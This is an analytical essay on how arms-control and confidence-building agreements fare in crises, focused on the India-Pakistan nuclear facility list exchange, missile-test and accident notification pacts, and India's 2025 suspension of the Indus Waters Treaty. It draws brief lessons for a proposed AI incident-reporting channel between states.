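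Coe and Vaynman were explaining why states rarely sign agreements, but their two conditions also suggest how an approaching war affects an existing one. Extra weapons are worth more when fighting is near, so G rises and the floor goes up. The location of a missile launcher is also worth more to a government that may soon bomb it, so W climbs faster and the ceiling comes down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in calm times monitoring has to catch at least 60 percent of attempts to cheat and remains safe up to 80 percent. If war looks likely, the floor might rise to 75 percent and the ceiling fall to 50, leaving no acceptable level of monitoring. Each side would then have a legitimate reason to shut out inspectors, but doing so would give the other good reason to suspect cheating.

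Iraq came close to this situation before the American invasion of 2003. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. Iraq had good reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The parallel is imperfect, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

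Their other cases show how states have got round the problem. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", but the powers could agree on battleships because spies and newspapers could count them. States could later count missile silos by satellite. For the INF Treaty, the United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place, and proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

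Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors, neutral monitors and more open societies to help. Sensors that need no permission from the other side look the most dependable in a crisis. A neutral monitor is useful only while both sides trust it, and the teams in Iraq worked for the United Nations. The argument matters less for agreements that need little checking, such as a promise to report accidents. It matters a good deal for promises about how armed forces use AI, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) has already applied it to monitoring data centres.

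### Linkage

An agreement can also end when neither party has cheated or wants to. Suppose it is worth 10 a year to one state and 2 to the other. If the two quarrel over something else, the second state can suspend the agreement, losing 2 itself but depriving the first of 10. It will be tempted to do so whenever it expects to win a concession worth more than the 2 it loses. If the agreement were worth 6 to each, suspending it would hurt both equally. A government might still do it, for applause at home or because it thought it could hold out longer, but it would be a poor way to apply pressure. India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty in 2025 is a recent example of a state applying pressure through an agreement that the other side needed more.

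Linkage can also protect agreements. Downs and colleagues list it among the ways states enforce treaties, citing American dealings with the Soviet Union when Henry Kissinger ran US foreign policy. A state may keep a promise it dislikes because breaking it would endanger a trade deal it wants. But a breakdown over trade or territory can then also lead the state to break its promise.

A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes recent treaty failures of this sort to a wider geopolitical breakdown. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the war caused the suspension. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and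 the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, says arms control was already precarious before the invasion, with the INF Treaty and others abandoned. Dodge says that Russia had violated New START before suspending it, which would make this a case of ordinary cheating.

A government can also punish a rival without suspending an agreement, by declining to answer, as China has done with American calls during past tensions. Not answering takes little effort, needs no legal step and is easy to reverse. The agreement stays in force but goes unused, which for an incident channel is as bad as cancellation.

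### Three questions that divide the camps

Optimists and sceptics agree on more than they seem to. Both expect states to abandon agreements that become too burdensome, and both would be surprised if intrusive inspections continued during a war. They disagree on three questions.

**Does design matter, or only interest?** Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. Sceptics go further and say that interest also decides what happens after the deal is made. The best test would compare two agreements between the same rivals in the same crisis, equally valuable to both sides but designed differently. It would be evidence for design if the agreement with a fixed routine and evenly balanced obligations survived and the other did not, or if a redesign changed behaviour while interests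 stayed the same, as with the oil tankers. The sceptics would have the better case if well-designed and badly designed agreements failed alike, or if survival simply depended on how much each side needed the agreement.

An agreement that stays in force may still go unused in a crisis. Exchanging a required list on time shows only that the parties observe the agreement. Evidence of use would be a dated message, sent during or close to the fighting, that changed what the recipient did. Unanswered calls would be evidence that the agreement went unused, as would accidents that plainly called for a warning nobody sent. A silent hotline proves little if nothing happened that it was meant to handle. Governments also keep many of these exchanges secret for decades, so recent crises will probably appear to have involved less communication than they did.

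**Does AI resemble the past cases?** McNamara describes a disagreement over whether nuclear comparisons are helpful or distract from what is new about AI. The comparison would be stronger if governments could recognise a serious AI incident in time to report it, and if the government receiving the report could check it well enough to tell a fault from an attack. It would be weaker if private companies learned of incidents long before their governments did, or if events moved faster than officials could exchange messages. Commitments to restraint also depend on what each side thinks it could win. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both powers accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If either government believed that a lead in AI would be decisive and permanent, it would have little reason to accept restraint, and nuclear history would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

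## The India-Pakistan nuclear agreements that kept operating

India and Pakistan have been rivals since they became separate states in 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They have made a few small nuclear agreements, none of which limits the weapons themselves. The oldest, signed in 1988, forbids each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations and requires the two governments to tell each other every New Year's Day where those installations are. They exchanged lists for the 35th year in a row on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they had spent four days striking each other's territory with missiles and drones.

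Later agreements cover missile tests (2005) and accidents with nuclear weapons (2007). Together with the 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have done better than a sceptic would predict, although the unbroken yearly exchange of lists of those installations is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

### Two countries afraid of an air raid

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* traces the 1988 agreement to that raid, which made Pakistan's leaders worry about their own nuclear sites. In 1984 they reportedly received intelligence that India and Israel were planning to attack the nuclear plant at Kahuta, and they responded by displaying their new American F-16 fighters. This alarmed India because the jets could also bomb Indian nuclear installations, which meant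 both countries now had nuclear sites that an enemy could attack.

Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, had offered India a general no-war pact. In 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, reportedly proposed a much narrower promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Before the two countries signed an agreement, India held a huge army exercise, Brasstacks, in 1986 and 1987, and Pakistan again feared an attack on its nuclear sites. After Zia's death in August 1988, the newly elected Benazir Bhutto invited Gandhi to Islamabad, where the two countries' foreign secretaries signed the agreement on 31 December.

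This history partly supports Gray's argument that rivals make agreements only after relations improve, since Gandhi and Bhutto were trying to reset ties. But they were also responding to a danger both countries had felt for years, and the agreement lasted much longer than the reset.

### Three articles and two lists

The agreement fits on two pages. Article I forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country, and it also forbids encouraging or indirectly taking part in such an action. It defines installations broadly:

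- nuclear power reactors and research reactors
- plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel
- any other installation holding fresh or used nuclear fuel and materials "in any form"
- stores of significant quantities of radioactive material

The agreement has no exceptions, whereas the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only nuclear power stations, and that protection can lapse under certain conditions. Some of the agreement's wording is loose. The word "attack" appears only in its title, and the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) points out that "any action" could cover sabotage or a cyberattack, although the negotiators did not have these in mind. The phrase "aimed at" seems to exclude a missile that goes astray.

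Article II requires each government to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on 1 January every year and whenever there is a change. The agreement came into force on 27 January 1991, and the governments exchanged their first lists on 1 January 1992. The agreement provides for no inspections, no review meetings and no way to settle disputes.

Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that it gave Pakistan's list to a representative of the Indian High Commission in Islamabad, while India's foreign ministry gave India's list to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi. Because the two handovers happen at the same time, neither government has to go first without knowing whether the other will follow. The exchange also needs only one diplomat in each capital, so it can continue after both countries have sent most of each other's diplomats home.

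Both governments keep the lists secret but announce the exchange each 1 January. The exchange is therefore a poor example of the low political visibility that optimists recommend, since anyone who reads the news that day can learn that their government has just cooperated with the enemy.

### Which crises tested the agreement

The agreement contains two promises, and a crisis may not test both. It tests the promise to exchange lists only if 1 January falls during the crisis, and the promise not to attack only if one side is striking targets inside the other country.

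| Crisis | Military action | Was a list due? |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, spring to July 1999 | Fighting on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir | No |
| Standoff, December 2001 to October 2002 | Mass mobilisation and artillery fire, but no invasion | Yes, on 1 January 2002 |
| Mumbai, November and December 2008 | Military alerts, but no Indian strike | On 1 January 2009, as the crisis eased |
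| Uri, September 2016 | Indian commando raids just across the line in Kashmir, which Pakistan denies took place | No |
| Balakot, February 2019 | One Indian air raid and one Pakistani reply | No |
| May 2025 | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks | No |

In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain heights near Kargil, above the road that supplies India's forces in the Ladakh region. India drove them out by late July. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, recounts the war in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026). India used its air force but ordered the pilots not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, so the question of bombing a Pakistani reactor did not arise. The next exchange of nuclear facility lists was not due until January 2000.

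The standoff that began in December 2001 was the best test of the list exchange. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops and Pakistan mobilised in response. India recalled its ambassador. On 30 December the Indian defence minister, George Fernandes, said that India could survive a nuclear strike and hit back, and that "Pakistan would be finished". The two governments exchanged their lists on schedule two days later.

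In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), Moeed Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and his co-author Zeb call that exchange a "vivid example" of a reassuring gesture. Sood records the exchange too, but dates the first positive signal to 12 January, when Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, condemned the attack and banned five militant groups. Sood's account seems more accurate, because the mobilisation continued for months. The exchange shows that the governments could keep to a routine while threatening each other, but there is little sign that it calmed anyone.

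In November 2008 ten gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 174 people in Mumbai. Pakistan put its forces on alert, but India did not strike. Senior officers from the two armies spoke on 28 December, and the governments exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities four days later. The February 2019 crisis was more violent. After a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police, Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded the next day, shooting down an Indian jet and capturing its pilot, whom it returned on 1 March. Both sides chose their targets to limit escalation, and as far as is known, neither came near a nuclear site.

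Of the 35 exchanges, one took place in the middle of an acute crisis and another near the end of one. The other 33 mostly show that officials can keep up a routine exchange in years of bad relations. The promise not to attack had hardly been tested before May 2025.

### May 2025 and the Kirana Hills

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) describes the fighting that followed as the most serious between the two countries since their 1971 war. For the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and both attacked with drones.

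On 10 May India struck several Pakistani airfields. One of them, Nur Khan, is just over a mile from the headquarters of the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to BusinessWorld. Another was at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely believed to store nuclear weapons underground. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon.

Rumours then spread online that India had hit the Kirana Hills and released radiation. A supposed Pakistani government memo confirming a leak circulated on 13 May, but Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes that pointed to a forgery. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) quotes Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force, who had told reporters, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." It also reports that the International Atomic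 Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that according to the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked or released radiation.

The IAEA's statement settles the question of a leak about as well as anyone outside Pakistan could, but it does not rule out a strike on the hills. In July the imagery analyst Damien Symon published a satellite picture that he said showed where an Indian strike had landed there. According to Business Today (2025), he saw no sign in the damage that a weapon had reached anything underground, and he thought India might have meant the strike as a warning.

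If Symon is right, it is hard to say whether India broke the agreement. The definition of an installation covers nuclear materials in any form, so it could include a weapons store. Article I does not limit protection to listed sites, so leaving the Kirana Hills off Pakistan's list would not make them a lawful target. But a missile fired at a bare hillside as a warning might not be "aimed at" damaging the store beneath it. The agreement has no procedure for the two governments to settle such a question, and it gives the IAEA no role.

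No one has shown that either country struck a declared nuclear site. Four days after the ceasefire, Rabia Akhtar, who also co-wrote the Stanley Center's paper, said in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that the agreement had prevented direct strikes on such sites. But the absence of strikes doesn't show that the agreement was the reason.

By January 2026, India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and Pakistan had reserved the right to suspend every agreement between the two countries. They still exchanged lists of their nuclear installations that month, as News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported.

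### What Lahore promised

In February 1999, nine months after the nuclear tests, the two prime ministers met in Lahore and their governments signed a memorandum on nuclear risks. It was much more ambitious than the 1988 agreement. According to the Stimson Center's summary, it was meant to lead to measures for preventing nuclear conflict and to promote arms control and disarmament.

Within months the two armies were fighting at Kargil. According to Sood, Pakistan's army had begun preparing that operation before the previous winter, so it was already under way when the leaders met. The war and the 2001-02 standoff halted the nuclear talks until 2004. Negotiators then put in place some of the measures outlined at Lahore, namely a hotline between the foreign secretaries and the agreements of 2005 and 2007. They never produced an arms control agreement. None of the measures has an inspection system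 or regular compliance reviews. The last expert-level nuclear talks took place in December 2012.

The memorandum is the closest thing to a control case for the 1988 agreement, since the same rivals made both. The memorandum was broader and stalled in its first crisis, while the narrower 1988 agreement kept operating. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1988 agreement set out fully defined duties and the memorandum mostly committed the governments to further work. A promise to negotiate fails whenever the parties stop talking, as they do in a crisis.

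### Notice of missile tests

A missile test can look like an attack until the missile comes down, and Indian and Pakistani commanders have very little time to tell the difference. The 2005 agreement deals with this in four ways:

- A government must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test.
- It must not launch from within 40 kilometres of the border or of the line dividing Kashmir.
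- The planned impact area must be at least 70 kilometres from either.
- The missile's planned path must not cross them, and must keep a minimum distance from them.

Both governments must also warn aircraft and ships to keep away. The agreement covers ballistic missiles launched from land or sea against surface targets. It does not cover cruise missiles, although both countries have them and an Indian one strayed into Pakistan in 2022.

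Before the agreement existed, both countries tested missiles during the 2001-02 standoff, and Sood says they notified each other in advance. He thinks the tests were meant for audiences at home, while the notices were meant to keep the adversary from panicking. Pakistan tested three types of ballistic missile within four days in May 2002, and the Stimson Center says Pakistan's tests during the standoff alarmed India and set off urgent diplomacy in Western capitals. Advance notice may prevent a missile test from being mistaken for an attack, but the other side can still see the test as a threat.

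Compliance since 2005 has been good but incomplete. India tested a submarine-launched missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan. The agreement refers to surface-to-surface missiles, so it may be debatable whether it covers one fired from under water, but Pakistan resented not being told. Observers also disagree about whether the two countries notify each other of short-range missile tests.

Two days after the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan warned aircraft away from part of the Arabian Sea for a missile test on 24 and 25 April. South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, took this as a sign that Pakistan was still following the agreement. The warning is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a direct message to India would be, because a government has reasons to warn aircraft away from a missile's path even without an agreement.

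The agreement did not cover the ballistic missiles Pakistan fired at India in May, because they were not tests. It reduces one source of confusion before a war but helps little after a war has begun.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The 2007 agreement is the closest of the three to the planned AI incident channel, because it requires a government to report its own dangerous failure to a rival. Each country must take precautions against accidents involving its nuclear weapons. If an accident could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war, the country responsible must notify the other immediately, limit the radiological damage, and avoid actions that the other could misinterpret. It can send urgent messages through the foreign secretaries' hotline or the line between the two armies' operations chiefs.

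The agreement therefore specifies what kind of event a government must report and whom it should contact, both of which the American and Chinese statements of September 2026 leave open. It does not cover accidents at civilian nuclear plants. Pakistan proposed an agreement on early notice of nuclear emergencies in 2012, but India thought the existing international conventions were enough.

Neither country has reported a nuclear weapons accident since 2007, so neither has had to send a notice under that year's agreement. The 2007 agreement's legal status is also harder to establish than that of the 1988 agreement, which both governments publicly reaffirm every January. The two countries renewed the 2007 agreement in February 2017, and the Stimson Center still counted it among the existing measures in 2024, but there is little public evidence of its status since then.

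### The record on the three tests

| Promise | In force | Observed | Used in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange lists (1988) | Yes | Yes, every year since 1992, though the lists may be incomplete | Arguably, as reassurance in January 2002 |
| Do not attack nuclear sites (1988) | Yes | Yes for declared sites, as far as is known; unresolved for the Kirana Hills | No known case of a government invoking it |
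| Give notice of missile tests (2005) | Apparently | Mostly, with lapses | Probably, in April 2025 |
| Give notice of accidents (2007) | Uncertain | No reported accident to judge by | Never needed |

It is easiest to show that an agreement can survive a crisis when the duties it imposes are routine. Neither India nor Pakistan has ever had to decide whether to send an embarrassing nuclear warning during a confrontation, so there is no evidence of whether they would, which is the most important question for an incident channel.

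### Why the lists kept coming

A fixed date seems to help keep an agreement operating. India and Pakistan are due to exchange their lists of nuclear facilities every 1 January, and they have done so every time. Notice of a missile test is due only when a government chooses to conduct one, and compliance has been slightly worse. The foreign secretaries' hotline depends on an official deciding to call the other side, and as far as the Stimson Center knows, nobody has used it in a crisis. In January 2002, officials were due to exchange the lists unless someone ordered them not to.

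This pattern could also arise because the most routine duty is among the least politically difficult. Handing over an envelope is easier than telephoning an enemy whom the public wants to punish. The lists seldom change, and each government probably learns little from them, which fits the optimists' hypothesis about agreements that reveal little intelligence.

The exchange is easy to keep up, but that cannot be the whole explanation for its survival. In the repeated game described earlier, even an agreement that is easy to keep collapses in a crisis if the parties would hardly miss it, and a list of familiar coordinates is not worth much. The exchange probably continues because stopping it would cause alarm. If India withheld its list one January, Pakistan would ask whether India was planning to attack Pakistani reactors, and would have to prepare for that. The exchange has therefore become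 more valuable than the coordinates themselves, and its value grows when war looks likely. It may have taken years of repetition to acquire that value, in which case a new agreement would not have the same protection.

The Stanley Center gives much of the credit for the agreement's survival to its narrow scope. It therefore resists proposals, such as those of the South Asia specialist Toby Dalton, to extend the agreement to large dams or to add information-sharing about terrorist threats to nuclear sites. The contrast with Lahore supports this caution. But the hotline is also narrow and nobody uses it, so narrow scope probably makes an agreement easier to keep without making anyone more willing to use it.

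### Whether the restraint needed a treaty

The reasons for the lists do not explain why neither country attacked nuclear sites. In May 2025 neither had much reason to bomb a reactor. Fallout could have crossed their shared border, either country could have retaliated in kind and, most importantly, both have nuclear weapons. The Indians and Pakistanis interviewed for McClafferty's study saw little incentive for either side to use those weapons first and thought both governments could control escalation. That belief also made the governments more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. An air force could therefore feel free to hit runways while avoiding nuclear sites, with or without an agreement.

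Pakistan's list of nuclear sites probably omits its weapons stores, one of which is believed to lie beneath the Kirana Hills. If India deliberately spared that store, its restraint extended beyond the declared sites, and deterrence again explains this better than the list does. But deterrence doesn't explain well why the two countries exchange lists, since they would deter each other equally well without them.

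The agreement may still have helped. An air force that has the coordinates of its enemy's nuclear sites can mark them as off limits, which could prevent a mistake when planners are choosing missile and drone targets in a hurry. But no evidence has emerged that Indian or Pakistani planners ever dropped a target because of the agreement.

Other critics accept that the agreements lasted but think they achieved too little. Antoine Levesques and his colleagues at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whom the Stimson Center quotes, call the 1988 agreement "largely symbolic" because the lists seldom change and presumably leave out many sensitive targets. They add that the unbroken exchange is "not insignificant". Dalton sees little practical value left in the agreement. Other researchers say the lists omit newly built facilities. Without inspections, each government can only check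 the other's list against its own intelligence, which cannot prove that the list is complete.

The critics are also right that the agreements have not led to anything larger. India and Pakistan have made no new nuclear agreement since 2007, and the existing ones have not produced the trust that supporters of confidence-building measures hope for. This is strong evidence against the idea that small agreements between rivals grow into big ones, but much weaker evidence against the claim at issue here, that a small agreement can keep working on its own.

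A longer war would be a harder test of the promise not to attack nuclear sites. According to the Stimson Center's account of the May 2025 conflict, both governments were trying to limit escalation, and the United States played a major part in ending the fighting after four days. The promise has therefore survived a short conflict that neither side wanted to expand. It has not yet been tested in a war in which one country was losing badly or believed it could survive only by destroying the other's nuclear weapons on the ground.

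## The India-Pakistan agreements suspended in 2025

On 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The treaty divides the rivers that both countries depend on, and both had kept to it since 1960. India kept its nuclear agreements with Pakistan through the same crisis, so comparing them with the water treaty may help explain why India treated it differently.

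### Six rivers and two commissioners

The partition of British India in 1947 left India upstream of Pakistan on rivers that Pakistani farms needed. The two countries made a short agreement on water in 1948, but Pakistan denounced it two years later, according to a legal analysis in the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel (2026) that India's embassy in Bhutan posted on its website. The World Bank then brokered talks that nearly collapsed more than once, and the two countries signed the Indus Waters Treaty on 19 September 1960.

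The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). Pakistan's share is about 80 percent of the water, according to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026). But the western rivers pass through Indian-held territory before reaching Pakistan. India may use them for limited purposes, such as irrigation and hydroelectric power, as long as it does not store or divert large volumes, according to Arab News.

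Each country appoints a commissioner, normally a senior engineer, and the two commissioners form the Permanent Indus Commission. The treaty requires them to meet at least once a year and to exchange their daily river flow readings once a month. Pakistan needs these readings to plan irrigation, prepare for floods and check how India is running its dams.

If the commissioners cannot settle a technical question, either country can take it to a neutral expert, who is also an engineer. The treaty provides for a court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, to hear wider disputes. The World Bank signed the treaty for limited purposes and helps appoint the expert and the court, but it cannot make either country comply.

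Neither India nor Pakistan can lawfully withdraw from the Indus Waters Treaty on its own. Under Article XII, the treaty "shall continue in force until terminated by a duly ratified treaty" between the two governments, and amending it also requires a ratified treaty between them.

### Three wars and a long dispute

India and Pakistan honoured the Indus Waters Treaty through three wars and several smaller conflicts, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). The wars were those of 1965, 1971 and 1999. India owed Pakistan ten yearly instalments towards new canals and kept paying them after the 1965 war. India was upstream in all three wars, so geography alone cannot explain why it acted differently in 2025.

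Relations over the rivers began to worsen in 2016 because of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration in August, and in October India asked for a neutral expert to examine nearly the same questions. The World Bank paused both requests that December and let both go ahead in 2022 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence*, 2025). India argues that Pakistan had no right to a court before an expert had considered the matter, and does not recognise the court.

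Between the two requests, militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told officials that blood and water could not flow together. India did not suspend the treaty then, but Modi had linked it to terrorism more than eight years before the Pahalgam attack.

India sent Pakistan formal notices in January 2023 and August 2024 asking to renegotiate the treaty. India says Pakistan refused, while Pakistan says it was always willing to discuss India's concerns. Either way, Pakistan had little reason to hurry, since the existing terms suited it and could not change without its consent.

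### India's two explanations

India's foreign secretary said on 23 April that the abeyance would last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". The water ministry's letter to Pakistan the next day set no condition for ending the abeyance. The ministry began with India's requests to revise the treaty, citing changes in population and the need for clean energy, and then accused Pakistan of terrorism that had kept India from making full use of its rights. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces the letter in full.

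Pakistan told the court that India was using the attack to force a renegotiation. The attack explains the timing of the suspension. India had already complained about the treaty, which may help explain why it chose this one and makes the suspension a less pure example of linkage.

On 24 April, Pakistan's National Security Committee cut diplomatic, air and road links in return and warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's water as an act of war, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). Pakistan's water ministry answered India's letter on 8 May, the second day of the fighting. It wrote that "abeyance" was not a term of international law, that the treaty remained in force and that Pakistan would keep complying. It also invited India to take any complaint through the treaty's dispute procedure. India had not replied by 11 June.

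The committee also reserved the right to suspend the Simla Agreement, which the two countries signed in 1972 after their war of 1971. It commits them to settle their disputes peacefully, and it turned the ceasefire line in Kashmir into today's Line of Control. Pakistan does not appear to have carried out the threat. In June 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, called the agreement dead, but the foreign ministry then said that the government had made no formal decision to end any agreement with India. Suspending the agreement could have cast doubt on the status of a line that both armies rely on, while reserving the right to do so carried almost no risk for Pakistan.

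### Less data, but not much less water

India stopped sharing the river readings and was still withholding them in September 2026, according to *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026). During the monsoon floods of August 2025, India still alerted Pakistan to high water, but it did so through its High Commission in Islamabad and described the alerts as humanitarian. Pakistan complained that they should have come through the Indus commission. The alerts were useful, but India now decided when to send information that the treaty had obliged it to share.

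Pakistan also accuses India of manipulating the flow of the Chenab. Readings that Pakistan gave the Court of Arbitration show two large swings, one at the start of May 2025 and another from the end of May into June. Pakistan blamed the swings on India emptying and refilling the reservoir at its Baglihar dam to flush out sediment, which the treaty restricts. Pakistan's commissioner asked his Indian counterpart for an explanation on 27 May and had not received one when Pakistan wrote to the court in June. The court recorded the accusation in its June award without ruling on it. Pakistan could measure the water arriving from India, but without India's data it could not easily tell routine maintenance from a threat.

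India cannot use much more water from the western rivers until it builds reservoirs, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) reported that large-scale storage or diversion was still years away. India is planning for it, however. In June 2026 it dismissed Pakistani objections to a tunnel connecting the Chenab to the Beas and to flushing silt from the Salal dam, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026).

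### The legal arguments

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out when a state may suspend a treaty. Neither India nor Pakistan has joined it, and it is newer than the Indus treaty, but many of its rules reflect customary law, which binds states anyway. Two of them matter most here:

- **Material breach (Article 60).** A state may suspend a treaty if the other party has repudiated it or violated a provision essential to its purpose.
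- **Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62).** A state may suspend a treaty if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform.

India has not formally invoked either rule. It says that it acted within its rights as a sovereign nation, that the world has changed since 1960, and that Pakistan has used legal challenges to obstruct projects the treaty allows. Kuensel makes a fuller case for material breach, arguing that terrorism violates the "goodwill and friendship" in the treaty's preamble and that Pakistan skipped an essential step when it went to a court of arbitration before a dispute had formally arisen.

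Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* suggests a different defence, necessity, which can excuse a state that breaks a rule to protect an essential interest. The doctrine suits a temporary suspension better than a permanent exit. But India would have to show that continuing to carry out the treaty endangered its security or other essential interests, and that its response was proportionate. That may be difficult, because it is hard to see how withholding river readings would protect India from attacks by gunmen.

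Pakistan denies any role in the Pahalgam attack. It argues that the accusation would not justify suspending the treaty even if it were true, because terrorism is unrelated to the treaty's provisions and a state cannot breach a preamble. It also argues that the negotiators in 1960 foresaw the changes India complains about. Pakistan denies that the suspension is a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act that responds to another state's wrongdoing. A countermeasure must be proportionate and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance rather than punish it.

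War does not automatically end a treaty either. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on this subject in 2011. An annex lists the kinds of treaty that should normally continue during armed conflict, and Pakistan says the Indus treaty fits three of them: treaties on international watercourses, on permanent regimes, and on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The draft articles are not binding, but India would gain little from disputing them because it suspended the treaty two weeks before the fighting began.

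The annex does not list arms control or confidence-building measures, although a promise not to bomb reactors might count as part of the law of armed conflict. A lawyer relying on the list would have expected the water treaty to be at least as likely to survive as an agreement to notify the other side of missile tests. But India suspended the water treaty, and the next day Pakistan still warned aircraft away from a missile test.

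### The rulings and India's refusal

Five arbitrators appointed under the treaty made the rulings. Many news reports credit the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but it is only the secretariat, as its *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) makes clear.

The arbitrators ruled on 27 June 2025 that the abeyance could not take away their power to hear a case that Pakistan had begun in 2016. The precedents they cited included a 1972 ruling by the International Court of Justice, in an earlier dispute between India and Pakistan, that a state cannot disable a treaty's dispute procedure just by declaring the treaty suspended. They did not decide at that stage whether the abeyance was lawful. In August they issued an award that interpreted the treaty as generally requiring India to "let flow" the western rivers, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court's award*.

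On 31 August 2026, the Hague tribunal ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remained fully in force, and that neither India's sovereignty, nor alleged terrorism, nor changed circumstances, nor armed conflict justified suspending it, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*. The tribunal saw no armed conflict between the two countries at the time, and said that this kind of treaty would continue through one, according to Kashmir Life's *India Rejects IWT Tribunal Award*. It also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which is due in July 2027.

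India did not attend the hearing, so the arbitrators relied on its public statements. A contested case would have tested India's arguments better, but Article XII is hard to read as letting one country suspend the treaty alone.

India rejected the award the same day and said the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever". On 20 November 2026, its foreign ministry spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to Bishnu J in *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*. Two days earlier, at the UN Security Council, a Pakistani diplomat had accused India of trying to "weaponize water", and India's ambassador called the accusation propaganda.

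At the end of 2026, the arbitrators considered the treaty in force, but India did not and was not sharing river readings as the treaty required. Pakistan was still using the dispute procedure, and India was ignoring the results. Pakistan had won a judgment because the treaty had strong legal protection, but this had not made India comply, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status has little effect on whether states keep an agreement.

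### Why the water treaty and not the nuclear lists

The 1988 nuclear agreement makes the best comparison.

| | Indus Waters Treaty | 1988 nuclear agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | India is upstream, so Pakistan depends far more on the treaty | Both countries owe and receive the same things |
| Leverage | India can withhold data and alter the timing of flows now, and might divert water later | Either country can answer a missing list by withholding its own |
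| Public visibility | Very high, with years of political argument in both countries | A short announcement each January |
| Cost of breach | Lawsuits and protests, with a risk of war if the water stops | Immediate fear of an attack on nuclear sites |
| Reversibility | Data can resume at any time, but finished dams are hard to undo | A late list can still arrive, but a bombed reactor cannot be restored |

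Leverage is probably the most important difference. India could put pressure on Pakistan by suspending the water treaty, and Pakistan had nothing comparable to withhold on the rivers. India would have gained no such advantage by withholding its nuclear list.

The water treaty's visibility also made suspending it more useful to India's leaders. The government was under pressure to respond to a massacre, and it could announce the suspension within a day without using force. Suspending the nuclear exchange, which few voters follow, would have earned it much less credit. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the nuclear exchange is public too.

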